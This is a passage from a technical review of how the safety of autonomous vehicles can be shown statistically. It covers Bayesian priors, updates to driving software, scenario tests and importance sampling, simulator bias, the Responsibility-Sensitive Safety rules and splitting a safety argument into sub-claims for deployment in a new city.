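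They expect most of that prior confidence to come from simple safety subsystems. Each would do a limited job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, without machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest basing the starting value of θ on the proportion of earlier systems that passed the same kind of verification and turned out, after long use, to be free of safety faults. Failure-free simulation could then raise the value. Salako and Muhammad, in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, also point to formal methods for questioning experts, such as asking how surprised they would be by particular failures.

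The hard part is then justifying the prior. To become 90% confident in a rate of 10⁻⁹ by driving alone, the service would need 2.3 billion clean miles. An assessor who starts at 90% confidence has already assumed far more than the road test could show, and the 83 million miles only raise that confidence to 95%. If they should have started at 70%, the same miles would bring them to 83%, and if they should have started at 50%, to 68%.

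Such beliefs call for caution, because even expensively developed and verified systems can have serious faults. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, give two examples. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. They also doubt that a safety monitor for a car on public roads can be simple enough to verify thoroughly, since dangerous traffic situations can be complex and the car must still reach its destination in a reasonable time. Experience with a company's earlier vehicles may not help much either. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that even small changes in a system's architecture or functions can change its behavior significantly.

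CBI is still useful, because anyone who approves an early launch relies on prior confidence, whether or not they write it down. CBI requires them to state that confidence as a number, and a regulator can then ask where the number came from.

### What one fatal crash does

Strong prior confidence reduces the number of clean miles needed, but it can also mean that a failure increases that number much more. Suppose the service, with its 90% prior confidence, has one fatal crash and keeps the same software. To claim a rate of 10⁻⁸, it would then need about 1.7 billion miles in total, with no further fatal crash, instead of 83 million. With no prior knowledge, one crash would raise the requirement only from 300 million miles to 474 million.

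This happens because the worst prior is now one in which a good vehicle would be almost perfect, which makes a crash strong evidence that this vehicle isn't a good one. A vehicle with a fatal crash rate of 10⁻⁹ per mile, by contrast, could plausibly have one such crash through bad luck. Zhao and colleagues limit this effect by setting a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, reasoning that tires and engines can fail catastrophically even if the driving software is perfect. The required mileage depends heavily on that floor. Raising it to 10⁻¹² would cut the requirement to about 1 billion miles, and with no floor at all, no amount of driving without another fatal crash would restore the claim.

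An assessor who kept using the two points from the failure-free case would require only 339 million miles. Zhao and colleagues warn against the similar mistake of finding the worst prior for one question, such as the expected failure rate, and reusing it for another, such as confidence in a limit. The resulting error is always on the optimistic side.

Their own results require a great deal of driving after failures. With 43 deaths, supporting a claim that the rate is below 8.72 deaths per billion miles takes 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion for the prior that treats all rates as equally plausible. They defend the difference as in the interest of public safety. But 43 deaths in 79 billion miles is a rate 16 times lower than the claimed limit, and ordinary statistics would have supported the claim after far fewer miles. CBI is more useful when there are few failures or none.

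### Carrying old miles over to new software

When a company changes its software to fix the cause of a crash, the new version strictly speaking has no test miles. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) find it reasonable to object that this is too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old version's record is still relevant, though it is difficult to decide how relevant.

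Zhao and colleagues (2019) used 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when control passed from the software to a human test driver, to extrapolate the trend from version to version. The forecasts were useful for planning tests, but the researchers advise against using them to judge safety. A downward trend doesn't mean that every update is an improvement, and the forecast can't reflect a bad update until failures start to occur. Disengagements also depend on the human driver, who may trust better software more and so fail to take over when needed.

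The assessor can instead state a confidence φ that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, just enough to show a human-level death rate with 90% prior confidence. If φ is 100%, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% it needs 19 million clean miles, and at 80% about 170 million. That is more than the old version needed starting from zero miles, because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's failure rate but has only a weaker, indirect one about the new version's.

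Applying their formula to the service in city A, with a target of 10⁻⁹ and a claim of 10⁻⁸, gives the clean miles that a new version would need:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | After 83 million old miles | After 300 million | After 1 billion | After 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 24 million | 0 | 0 | 162 million |
| 95% | 91 million | 56 million | 123 million | 346 million |
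| 80% | 219 million | 224 million | 299 million | 521 million |

A longer clean record for the old version can increase the number of miles the new one needs. The worst prior here puts all its probability on three cases: both versions meet the target, both are too dangerous, or the old version is almost perfect and the new one is too dangerous. Clean miles by the old version make the second case less likely. But an almost perfect version is much more likely to drive 3 billion clean miles than one with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per mile, which has only a 5% chance of doing so. A very long clean record therefore makes the third case, in which the new version is too dangerous, more probable.

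A slightly different belief removes this effect. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, assume that the new version has probability φ of being no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's true failure rate. In their example, more clean miles on the old version always increase confidence in the new one, up to a ceiling. For an extremely long old record, the two-point formula with φ in place of θ gives the requirement for the new version. If an assessor is only 50% confident that either version meets its target, but 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old, the old miles can reduce the new version's requirement from 327 million clean miles to 83 million, but no further.

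Whether an assessor can defend this stronger belief depends on the kind of update. The case is clearest for adding an independent monitor that can only stop the car, because the new version should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. However, a monitor that brakes for no reason can get the car hit from behind. Fixing a known fault also supports the belief, but less strongly, because bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. Salako and colleagues distinguish both cases from replacing a system with one built by better methods, which supports a belief about what the two methods usually produce but not about these two systems in particular. A retrained neural network seems closer to this last case, because it may fail on scenes that the old network handled. Updates that aim only for a faster or smoother ride give no reason to expect better safety.

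The value of φ needs evidence too. Salako and colleagues would base it on how often similar changes have made things worse. By the calculation used earlier for cities, showing that at most 1% of updates do harm would take 299 harmless updates in a row, or nearly six years of weekly releases. Someone would also have to show that each update was harmless. A fleet of Waymo's size has about three injury crashes a week, far too few to tell whether the latest version is a little worse than the one before.

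### Confidence bootstrapping

Early in a rollout, a developer may need only a modest claim, for example that the fleet will probably operate for the next few months without a serious accident. Bishop and colleagues show how a limited period of operation without such an accident can justify a longer period, which can then justify an even longer one. They call this confidence bootstrapping.

Their calculation extends a method by Strigini and Povyakalo, in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. It starts from the assessor's confidence P that the system has no dangerous design faults, and so will never cause an accident through its design. Suppose the fleet has completed some amount of driving without an accident, and let u be the chance that a faulty system would have done the same. The probability of completing k times as much again is:

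(P + (1 − P) × uᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P) × u)

If u is close to 1, the faults are so rare that they probably won't cause an accident in the next period either. If u is close to 0, the driving so far would almost certainly have exposed them. The worst case lies in between and depends only on P and k. With a P of 92% and a k of 5, a fleet with a million accident-free miles could claim at least about a 95% chance of driving the next five million without an accident.

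With a k of 5, two clean months would cover the next ten for a fleet of constant size. A growing fleet drives the covered mileage in less time. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total mileage grows with the square of time, so reaching k + 1 times the mileage takes √(k + 1) times as long. For the same k, one clean year then covers about the next year and five months. If the company doubles production after five years, the period covered falls at once from 7.2 years to 5.8.

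In one example, a company operates five vehicles in a restricted environment, such as a mine, for two years. It then starts adding ten a month, and the period covered drops to ten months before it recovers. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the period above 15 months. In another example, a developer tests cars on public roads, starting with one car and a prior confidence of 80%, and accepts a 10% chance of an accident. This gives a k of 3, so the developer can run three cars in the second month and nine in the third. After 13 car-months without an accident, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

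Confidence bootstrapping is a sensible way to limit the harm done at each stage, but its confidence percentages can make it look like stronger evidence of safety than it is. If the accident being predicted is a fatal crash, average human drivers also have about a 95% chance of covering five million miles without one. Longer predictions depend almost entirely on the prior, and Bishop and colleagues say that the method "does not create evidence out of thin air". To be 95% confident about 100 times the past mileage, an assessor has to start out about 95% confident, so the past driving adds almost no confidence.

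The method also fails after a single accident caused by the system, because it relies on the assessor's confidence that the system would never cause one. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong warning. Later, even an acceptably safe fleet on public roads will have accidents, so the method no longer applies. The method also assumes that the software and its use stay the same. A developer that updates its cars' software every month would have to show each time that the new version is no worse.

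### Failure records without failure types

CBI is cautious only about the evidence the assessor gives it. Salako and Muhammad show how an incomplete record can lead to an optimistic conclusion even when the assessor uses CBI correctly.

In their scenario, a monitor checks each action the driving system proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can make an error by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing something dangerous (a false negative). Before seeing it in operation, the assessor is 90% confident that it makes at most 1.09 errors of either kind per 10 billion decisions. The assessor wants 95% confidence in some upper limit on the error rate. As long as the monitor makes no errors, it doesn't matter whether the log distinguishes the two kinds.

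Then the monitor makes one error. If the log records only that an error occurred, the assessor considers how likely a good monitor is to make any kind of error. If the log records that the error was a false negative, the assessor can draw a more pessimistic conclusion. A good monitor might make nearly all its errors by intervening needlessly and almost never miss a danger, in which case this error is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good.

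Knowing the type of an error can greatly increase the number of correct decisions needed to regain confidence. Suppose the error occurs after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows its type, and assumes that each type has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵, needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain the original confidence. An assessor who doesn't know the type needs about a thousand times fewer. If an assessor who knows the type can justify a minimum only for the two error rates combined, no number of correct decisions is enough.

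The factor of a thousand arises because, after so many correct decisions, the assessor is claiming a limit barely above the 1.09 per 10 billion that the engineers aimed for. For a limit 100 times higher, the same formulas give nearly the same number of further decisions, about 1.5 billion with the type and 1.4 billion without it. But the third result doesn't depend on the limit, so the practical question is whether anyone can justify a minimum rate for each type of error.

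If the error types are missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every combination that fits the record and using the lowest. With two errors of unknown type, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. They mention Peter Popov's related finding that a CBI assessment that ignored a vehicle's modes of operation was sometimes less cautious than one that included them.

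They also examine what happens if the assessor isn't sure that the monitor's errors are independent. In their example, worst-case confidence first rises as correct decisions accumulate, but eventually falls toward zero. This is because a long run of correct decisions might only mean that conditions have stayed easy, and this explanation gets more weight as the run grows longer.

Recording the type of each error requires simulation as well as better logging. If the monitor allows an action, engineers can often see from what happened next whether it was dangerous. But if the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, they can't tell whether the braking was needed without simulating what would have happened otherwise, including how other drivers would have reacted. The error count then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

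## Scenario tests, simulation and formal driving rules

Serious crashes are too rare to wait for, so companies stage difficult situations on closed tracks or in simulators. Some engineers also want vehicles to follow formal rules that make certain crashes impossible. These methods can greatly reduce the road miles needed, but the developer then has to know how often each situation occurs, how closely the simulator matches the road, or how badly other people drive, depending on the method.

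### Test results need weights

A scenario is a short stretch of driving in which something specific happens, such as another car cutting in. Engineers group scenarios into classes, then choose exact speeds and distances for each test. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give the formula that links the results to overall risk:

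overall failure rate = sum over all classes of (share of driving in the class × failure rate in the class)

The rates are per scenario, not per mile, and the tests measure only how often the vehicle fails in each kind of scenario, not how often each kind occurs. Suppose a vehicle fails in one in 10,000 left turns across traffic and in one in a million scenarios of every other kind. It has about two failures per million scenarios in a city where those turns make up 1% of scenarios, and about 21 in a city where they make up 20%, although its test results are the same.

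Even when a vehicle passes every test, the upper limit on its failure rate depends on the weights, meaning the share of driving that falls into each class. Suppose the vehicle passes 100 randomly chosen tests in each of 20 classes. If all 20 classes are equally common, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives a 95% upper limit of 0.15%. If the shares are unknown, nearly all the driving could fall into one class, and the limit rises to 3%. If the list leaves out a class, as a list drawn up in city A might leave out snow, the tests put no limit on the failure rate in that class.

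Engineers also tend to pick hard cases within a class, so they need weights inside each class too. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes a method that gets these weights from recorded driving. The method counts how often each class occurs per hour, simulates the vehicle's response, and adds up the expected failures. This is the right calculation, but according to the review, probably no list of scenarios could describe every influence on a real road. Testing a grid of speeds and distances also assumes that the vehicle's behavior changes smoothly between the tested values, which isn't always true.

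Developers often report coverage instead, meaning the share of the list that their tests have reached. They can't use full coverage to decide when to stop testing, because it doesn't translate into a failure rate.

### When scenario tests beat random miles

Scenario tests can still be a good way to find faults. Zhao and colleagues compare them with random driving for a vehicle that has a single fault, which causes a failure in a share q of ordinary scenarios. Engineers run t tests, and if any test fails, they remove the fault without creating another. Random driving misses the fault with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected failure rate afterward is:

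q × (1 − q)ᵗ

If each scenario test instead exposes the fault with probability d, the expected rate is q × (1 − d)ᵗ. Scenario tests therefore do better than ordinary driving when d is greater than q, that is, when they are more likely to expose the fault.

Whether they do depends on where the fault is. Suppose there are 100 classes of scenario and a budget of 10,000 tests, which the engineers divide equally. The fault affects only one class, where it causes a failure 1% of the time. The scenario tests include 100 from that class, however common it is on the road. The number of random tests from that class depends on how common it is:

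| Share of driving in the faulty class | Failures per million scenarios | Chance that random tests miss the fault | Chance that scenario tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 99% | 37% |
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1 in 500 million | 37% |

The two methods are equally good when the faulty class makes up one hundredth of driving, which is also its share of the scenario tests. Scenario tests are better if the class is rarer and worse if it is more common. In the first row they are better, but they can remove at most one failure per million. In the last row, they leave an expected 730 failures per million that random driving would almost certainly have eliminated.

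The number of faults found is a poor measure of how much safer the vehicle has become. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. A team could fix hundreds of these faults and hardly change the failure rate. However, once a fleet has driven millions of miles, that driving has probably exposed most of its common faults, which favors scenario tests from then on.

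### Importance sampling

Importance sampling allows engineers to test mostly dangerous situations and still estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic. They make dangerous scenarios more frequent, then give each crash a smaller weight to compensate:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × sum over all crashes of P(x)/Q(x)

Here n is the number of simulated scenarios, P(x) is how often scenario x occurs in ordinary traffic, and Q(x) is how often it occurs in the test. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the same kind of weight used to adjust old results for a new environment.

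Suppose a dangerous kind of cut-in occurs once in 100,000 scenarios, and the vehicle crashes in 5% of these cut-ins. Ordinary simulation would produce about one crash per two million scenarios. If the engineers make the cut-in occur once in ten scenarios, then 10,000 scenarios will contain about 1,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 1/10,000 because the engineers made the cut-in 10,000 times more frequent. The estimated crash rate is therefore 50/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in two million. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million scenarios to produce as many crashes.

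Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used a related method on OpenPilot, an open-source system that assists drivers on highways. At each stage, the method keeps the simulations that came closest to danger and varies them. This turns the tiny probability of a rare event into a product of larger probabilities that are easier to estimate. Norden and colleagues estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth as many simulations as the standard method.

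OpenPilot's users had driven more than 10 million miles by then, which at that rate would have included about 8,000 failures. But users are supposed to watch the road and take over, so a lack of reported crashes neither confirms nor refutes the estimate.

The weakness of all these methods is that P(x) may be wrong. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as the traffic model assumes, the true crash rate in the example is ten times the estimate. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Norden and colleagues used a model of human driving learned from highway recordings, and they call learning such a model a challenging open problem.

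### A crash rate for Autoware

The most complete recent attempt, mainly from the University of Michigan, is *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It proposes two tests that an outside assessor could run without access to a vehicle's software. One resembles a driving exam in which the vehicle must demonstrate a set of specific skills. The other uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate in simulated traffic.

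In the second test, the simulated drivers behave like people in recorded traffic until there is a chance of a crash. At each such moment, the program scores every nearby vehicle by multiplying the probability that its driver makes a dangerous move by the probability that the move causes a crash. The program makes the dangerous move more likely for the vehicle with the highest score, and the rest drive normally. If a driver would normally cut in 1 time in 10,000 and the program raises that to 1 in 10, a run in which the driver cuts in gets a weight of 1/1,000. A second altered move in the same run multiplies the weight again.

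This builds on a 2023 study in *Nature* by Feng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the new tests. That study used dense reinforcement learning, which avoids the curse of rarity by concentrating trial-and-error training on the moments when a crash is possible. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says this kind of traffic speeds up testing by orders of magnitude. The speed-up comes from changing Q(x), so the result still depends on the model of ordinary traffic that supplies P(x).

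Part II applies both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. In about 3,500 simulated laps of the university's test track, Autoware crashed an estimated three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate in Michigan. The runs also exposed faults. For example, Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout after replanning its path around another car, a problem its developers fixed.

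There are two reasons to be careful with the crash rate. The first is that Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception and gave it the true position of every object, so the estimate leaves out all perception errors. The second is that the simulated human drivers may not react like real people to an automated vehicle that stops for no reason. They had 2.93 crashes per million miles, very close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records, but the researchers had tuned the drivers' error rates to match crash statistics, so the agreement shows only that the tuning worked.

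Neither problem is likely to account for a 1,000-fold gap. However, the crash rate of a vehicle that crashes every 330 miles is easy to measure without importance sampling, since ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. Importance sampling is most useful when a vehicle's crash rate is close to the human rate, and in that case a modest error in the traffic model could decide whether the vehicle passes.

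Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills in the driving exam. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it collided with them in 79% of runs. It passed the cut-in test by avoiding a crash in all 36 cases, a number the researchers chose to reach 95% confidence.

Unlike the 95% for clean miles, this 95% depends on the assumption that a vehicle that passes one case will also pass similar ones. For cut-ins, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. Without that assumption, 36 passes on randomly chosen cases would show only, with 95% confidence, that the vehicle crashes in at most 8% of such cases. On the physical track, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software passed five cases in each of two skills. By the same calculation, five passes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%.

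### No test generator is best for every vehicle

*On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) proves a no-free-lunch theorem for testing programs that choose from the same set of test cases but try them in a different order or with different probabilities. Averaged over every possible vehicle, all such programs are equally likely to produce any given series of results, so a program that tries the most dangerous-looking cases first does no better on average than one that picks at random.

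For example, suppose a vehicle fails exactly one of 100 test cases, and each case is equally likely to be that one. A test program that never repeats a case needs 50.5 tests on average to find the failure, whatever order it runs them in. Learning from earlier results doesn't help, because a pass in one case gives no information about which of the remaining cases the vehicle will fail.

As in the theorems about learners, the premise that every possible vehicle is equally likely is implausible. Engineers know before they start testing that real vehicles have trouble with short gaps and high speeds. Weng and colleagues accept that search programs have worked well in practice, and explain that this doesn't contradict the theorem because the testers knew something about the system. A speed-up measured on one vehicle may therefore not carry over to another. Weng and colleagues also point out that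 a robot can fail a test after passing one that looks more hostile, judged by how sharply the other vehicles move.

The Michigan test must rely on an assumption of this kind because the assessor can't look inside the vehicle. The program uses a model of a human driver to judge which moves are dangerous, so it concentrates on situations that are hard for people. If an automated vehicle has trouble where a person would have none, such as beside a mural of a bus, that failure will occur no more often than in ordinary simulation, although the estimated crash rate can still be correct on average.

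### Errors that more simulation can't remove

Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between a simulated failure rate and one measured on the road into three parts:

simulated estimate − road estimate = (simulated estimate − simulator's true rate) + (simulator's true rate − road's true rate) + (road's true rate − road estimate)

The first and last parts are sampling errors, which arise because the number of tests is finite. More simulated runs shrink the first, and more road tests shrink the last. The middle part is the simulator's bias, which stays the same however many runs the engineers add, unless they improve the simulator.

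They illustrate this with invented numbers for near-misses. A vehicle has 17 near-misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated scenarios (2.25%). The developer wants to be 95% sure that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other. The observed gap is 1.15 points, with a standard error of 0.88, so the probability that the rates are that close is only 83%.

The developer then doubles the simulated runs to 4,000 and records 102 near-misses, which raises the probability to 91%. Most of that increase comes from the simulated rate happening to rise to 2.55%. The standard error falls only to 0.85 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, even an unlimited number of runs would have raised the probability to only 85%.

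Next, the developer improves the simulator. It now gives 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%, and narrowly passes at the 95% level. A further 50,000 runs give a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% range from 2.69% to 2.98%. This range applies only to the simulator's rate. The road tests alone are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 2% to 5%.

A tolerance of two percentage points would be useless for crashes. If a vehicle crashes once in a million scenarios, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no crash, so a simulator that never produces a crash would match them perfectly. If a simulator shows no crashes, confirming from crash counts alone that it understates the real rate by at most 10⁻⁸ per mile would take 300 million crash-free road miles, as many as testing the vehicle directly. Zhao and colleagues therefore think that trust in a simulator must also come from the quality of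 its physics and development. They add that similar failure rates can come from very different failures, so a simulator with too many rear-end crashes and too few pedestrian ones might still pass.

A simulator that works for one version of the software may also fail for the next. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) imagine a new version that has a one in 100 million chance of doing something strange that confuses nearby human drivers and causes a crash. If no earlier version did this, the simulator probably doesn't model how people would respond. They conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the vehicle's driving decisions.

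That is true of the overall crash rate, but engineers can check parts of a simulator separately. Braking distances on wet asphalt, for example, are easy to measure and don't depend on the version of the planning software. People's reactions to unfamiliar behavior are much harder to check. Recorded drives avoid some of these problems, because engineers can replay real sensor data to a new version of the software. But *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* warns that changing a sensor, or just moving it, can make old recordings unrepresentative.

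The review examines ten ways to reduce road testing, and one of the more promising is extreme value analysis. Engineers record how close each encounter came to a collision, fit a curve to the closest ones, and extend it to estimate how often the distance would reach zero. In studies of human driving, this method needed far fewer miles than counting collisions and gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics. But the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near-misses, which may not be true for automated vehicles. For example, a car that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at all may have almost no near-misses before it hits someone.

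All ten methods had substantial shortcomings, and the review found no alternative that could fully replace road testing. The researchers say the ratings are their own judgments. Part of the car-parts maker Continental funded the research, and it would presumably have welcomed a cheaper alternative to road testing.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, prefer proving that a vehicle's decisions are safe to measuring how often they fail. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses common-sense driving rules mathematically. For instance, a vehicle must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly, and it must be careful where visibility is limited.

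The simplest rule sets a safe distance between two cars in the same lane. It covers the case in which the front car suddenly brakes hard, and the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes to a stop. The minimum safe distance is:

d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

- v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- t is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car accelerates during that time.
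- b is the least that it brakes afterward.
- B is the most that the front car brakes.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s, or about 45 miles per hour. The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 5 m/s² or more. If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 29 meters.

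The proof that a car following this rule never hits the one in front goes step by step:

1. The cars start at a safe distance, and they can't collide without first getting too close.
2. As soon as they are too close, the rear car has to respond, and within its response time it must start braking. By the definition of the safe distance, it can then come to a full stop without hitting the front car.
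3. Either the distance becomes safe again, or the rear car stops and waits until it is. In both cases the cars are back at step 1.

When several cars are nearby, the vehicle calculates an acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the approach to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and argue that there would be no accidents if everyone followed the rules.

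This is a much stronger result than any number of miles without incident could give, because it covers every combination of speeds and distances, including ones nobody has tested. It also still holds after a software update, as long as the new version obeys the rule. But it applies only to driving decisions, and it depends on the values in the formula and on the vehicle knowing where the other cars are.

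### Where the proof still needs statistics

The safe distance depends on the value chosen for B, the hardest braking to expect from the car in front. Raising B from 8 m/s² to 10 m/s² increases the safe distance in the example from 29 meters to 34. Allowing for braking however hard would mean treating the front car as if it were standing still, which requires 54 meters and, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note, doesn't permit a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set reasonable values. A lower value is more practical because it lets the vehicle follow more closely, but some drivers will brake harder than it allows, and how often they do so has to be estimated statistically.

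Snow also changes the values. If it reduces the automated vehicle's braking to 3 m/s², while the car in front has good winter tires and can brake at 5 m/s², the safe distance rises to about 44 meters. A vehicle that kept to its dry-road distance of 29 meters could hit the car in front without breaking the rule as programmed. The service in city A could use RSS in city B, but it would first have to find out how well its cars brake in the kinds of snow that fall there.

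The guarantee also covers only crashes that the vehicle causes. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't stop other cars from driving into it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that absolute safety is impossible. A vehicle could therefore obey every rule and still be in many crashes. Autoware had several collisions in roundabouts because it kept going when it had the right of way, even though another driver clearly wasn't going to stop. RSS does require a vehicle to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another, but how often it can do so depends on what other drivers do.

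Perception is the largest gap. If the vehicle doesn't detect the car ahead, it will follow its rules and hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that perception needs statistical testing. They aim for one death per billion hours of driving and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded data can support this if at least two independent sensing systems are used to detect each object.

The arithmetic works if the systems are independent. If each makes a dangerous error about once in 32,000 hours, both would do so in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. By the 3/p rule, 96,000 hours without a dangerous error would be enough to show this error rate for each system. But Butler and Finelli rejected the same argument for aircraft software, and a camera and a lidar may both fail in heavy snow.

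In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) use a fully probabilistic model. Hazards that require braking arise at random, at rates they estimated from recordings of human drivers. The vehicle may detect a hazard in time, detect it late or miss it. A missed hazard sometimes resolves itself, for example if the car ahead speeds up again, and a detected one can still end in a crash if another car cuts in too close.

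A model like this could show how much a formal rule improves safety, because better driving decisions reduce only the crashes that follow a correctly detected hazard. The model also requires separate hazard rates for intersections and open road, and for high and low speeds. Rates from human driving may not apply to an automated vehicle. If the vehicle leaves larger gaps, it will meet fewer sudden stops at close range, but more drivers may cut in front of it.

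## Building the limits into the safety argument

"The vehicle is safer than a human driver" leaves open which failures count, on which roads, and for which release of the software. If the service in city A wants to make such a claim about city B, it could write:

> Until the end of November 2027, release 7 of the driving software will average at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles, whoever is at fault, on the surface streets of city B in the city's normal weather. The confidence in this limit is 95%.

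Because the claim is about a rate, a single crash wouldn't refute it. A fleet with exactly this rate of fatal crashes has about a 10% chance of having one in 10 million miles. The claim has an end date because streets, traffic and sensors change. It also lapses as soon as the service installs another release or widens the ODD.

The comparison with human drivers is now a separate claim that needs its own evidence. One fatal crash per 100 million miles is close to the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, but human drivers on city B's surface streets may have a lower or higher rate.

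### Five sub-claims for city B

The service's operators don't know that snow is the only difference between the two cities, so their safety argument also has to allow for differences that nobody has noticed.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Unproved premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Familiar conditions: dry roads add at most 7 fatal crashes per billion miles | 658 million clean miles in city A | Dry roads, and the people on them, are alike in the two cities |
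| 2. New conditions: snow adds at most 2 per billion | 2.3 million clean miles in snow, and weather records that put snow at 0.1% of miles | The test snow was like city B's, and coming winters will be like past ones |
| 3. Unseen kinds of situation: these add at most 1 per billion | A million miles by survey cars in city B that met nothing unfamiliar | At most 1 in 4,600 unfamiliar situations leads to a fatal crash |
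| 4. Version: the cars in service fail no more often than the cars tested | A check that the software and sensors are identical | Nothing outside the check, such as remote staffing, has changed for the worse |
| 5. Complete data: the test record includes at least 99% of crashes | 459 of the fleet's crashes, drawn at random from police files, all of which appear in its log | The log and the police files don't tend to miss the same crashes |

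The first three limits add up to 10 per billion miles, or one per 100 million. The last two add nothing to that total, because they concern whether the counts behind the first three apply to the cars that will carry passengers.

The service doesn't have this evidence yet. City A's 300 million clean miles are less than half of what sub-claim 1 needs. A fleet of Waymo's size would take about 21 months to drive the rest, and release 7 would have to stay unchanged throughout. If the cars do badly in snow and the service retrains the software, it has to rely on sub-claim 4 to count every dry mile toward the new release, which assumes that the retraining did no harm in other conditions.

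### How doubt adds up

Any of the five pieces of evidence can mislead. If sub-claim 1 has a chance δ₁ of being wrong, sub-claim 2 a chance δ₂, and so on, then:

chance that at least one is wrong ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄ + δ₅

This holds however the errors are related. To keep the total at 5%, the service can allow each of the five sub-claims a 1% chance of error. Showing a limit of p takes ln(1/δ)/p clean miles, so cutting δ from 5% to 1% raises the requirement from 3.0/p to 4.6/p. For sub-claim 1, the requirement rises from 428 million to 658 million miles. Assuming the five errors are independent would barely help, since the total would be 4.9% instead of 5%.

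The shares don't have to be equal. Sub-claims 1 and 2 have 2% between them, and the service could give 1.9% to the first and 0.1% to the second. It would then need 566 million miles on dry roads instead of 658 million, and 3.5 million in snow instead of 2.3 million. Whether this split is better depends on how hard it is to get the extra miles in snow.

Dividing the failure rate among sub-claims requires many more miles than dividing the doubt. Splitting the doubt into five equal shares raises the miles needed for each sub-claim by 54%, while splitting the rate into five equal shares multiplies them by five. This is a reason not to split an argument more finely than the evidence requires.

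The sum also mixes two kinds of doubt. For sub-claims 1, 2 and 5, and for the survey in sub-claim 3, the 1% is the error rate of a sampling method. For sub-claim 4, it is an engineer's degree of belief that nothing relevant has changed. The total is therefore not a confidence level, and it is a probability only if the service treats every sub-claim in a Bayesian way. None of these allowances covers the premises in the last column.

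### A premise that testing can't give a confidence level

Sub-claim 3 depends on how the vehicle behaves in kinds of situation it has never encountered. As in the example with 20 kinds of situation, a vehicle that handles the untested kinds and one that fails in them can have the same test record. In Bayesian terms, driving 658 million miles does not change the odds between them.

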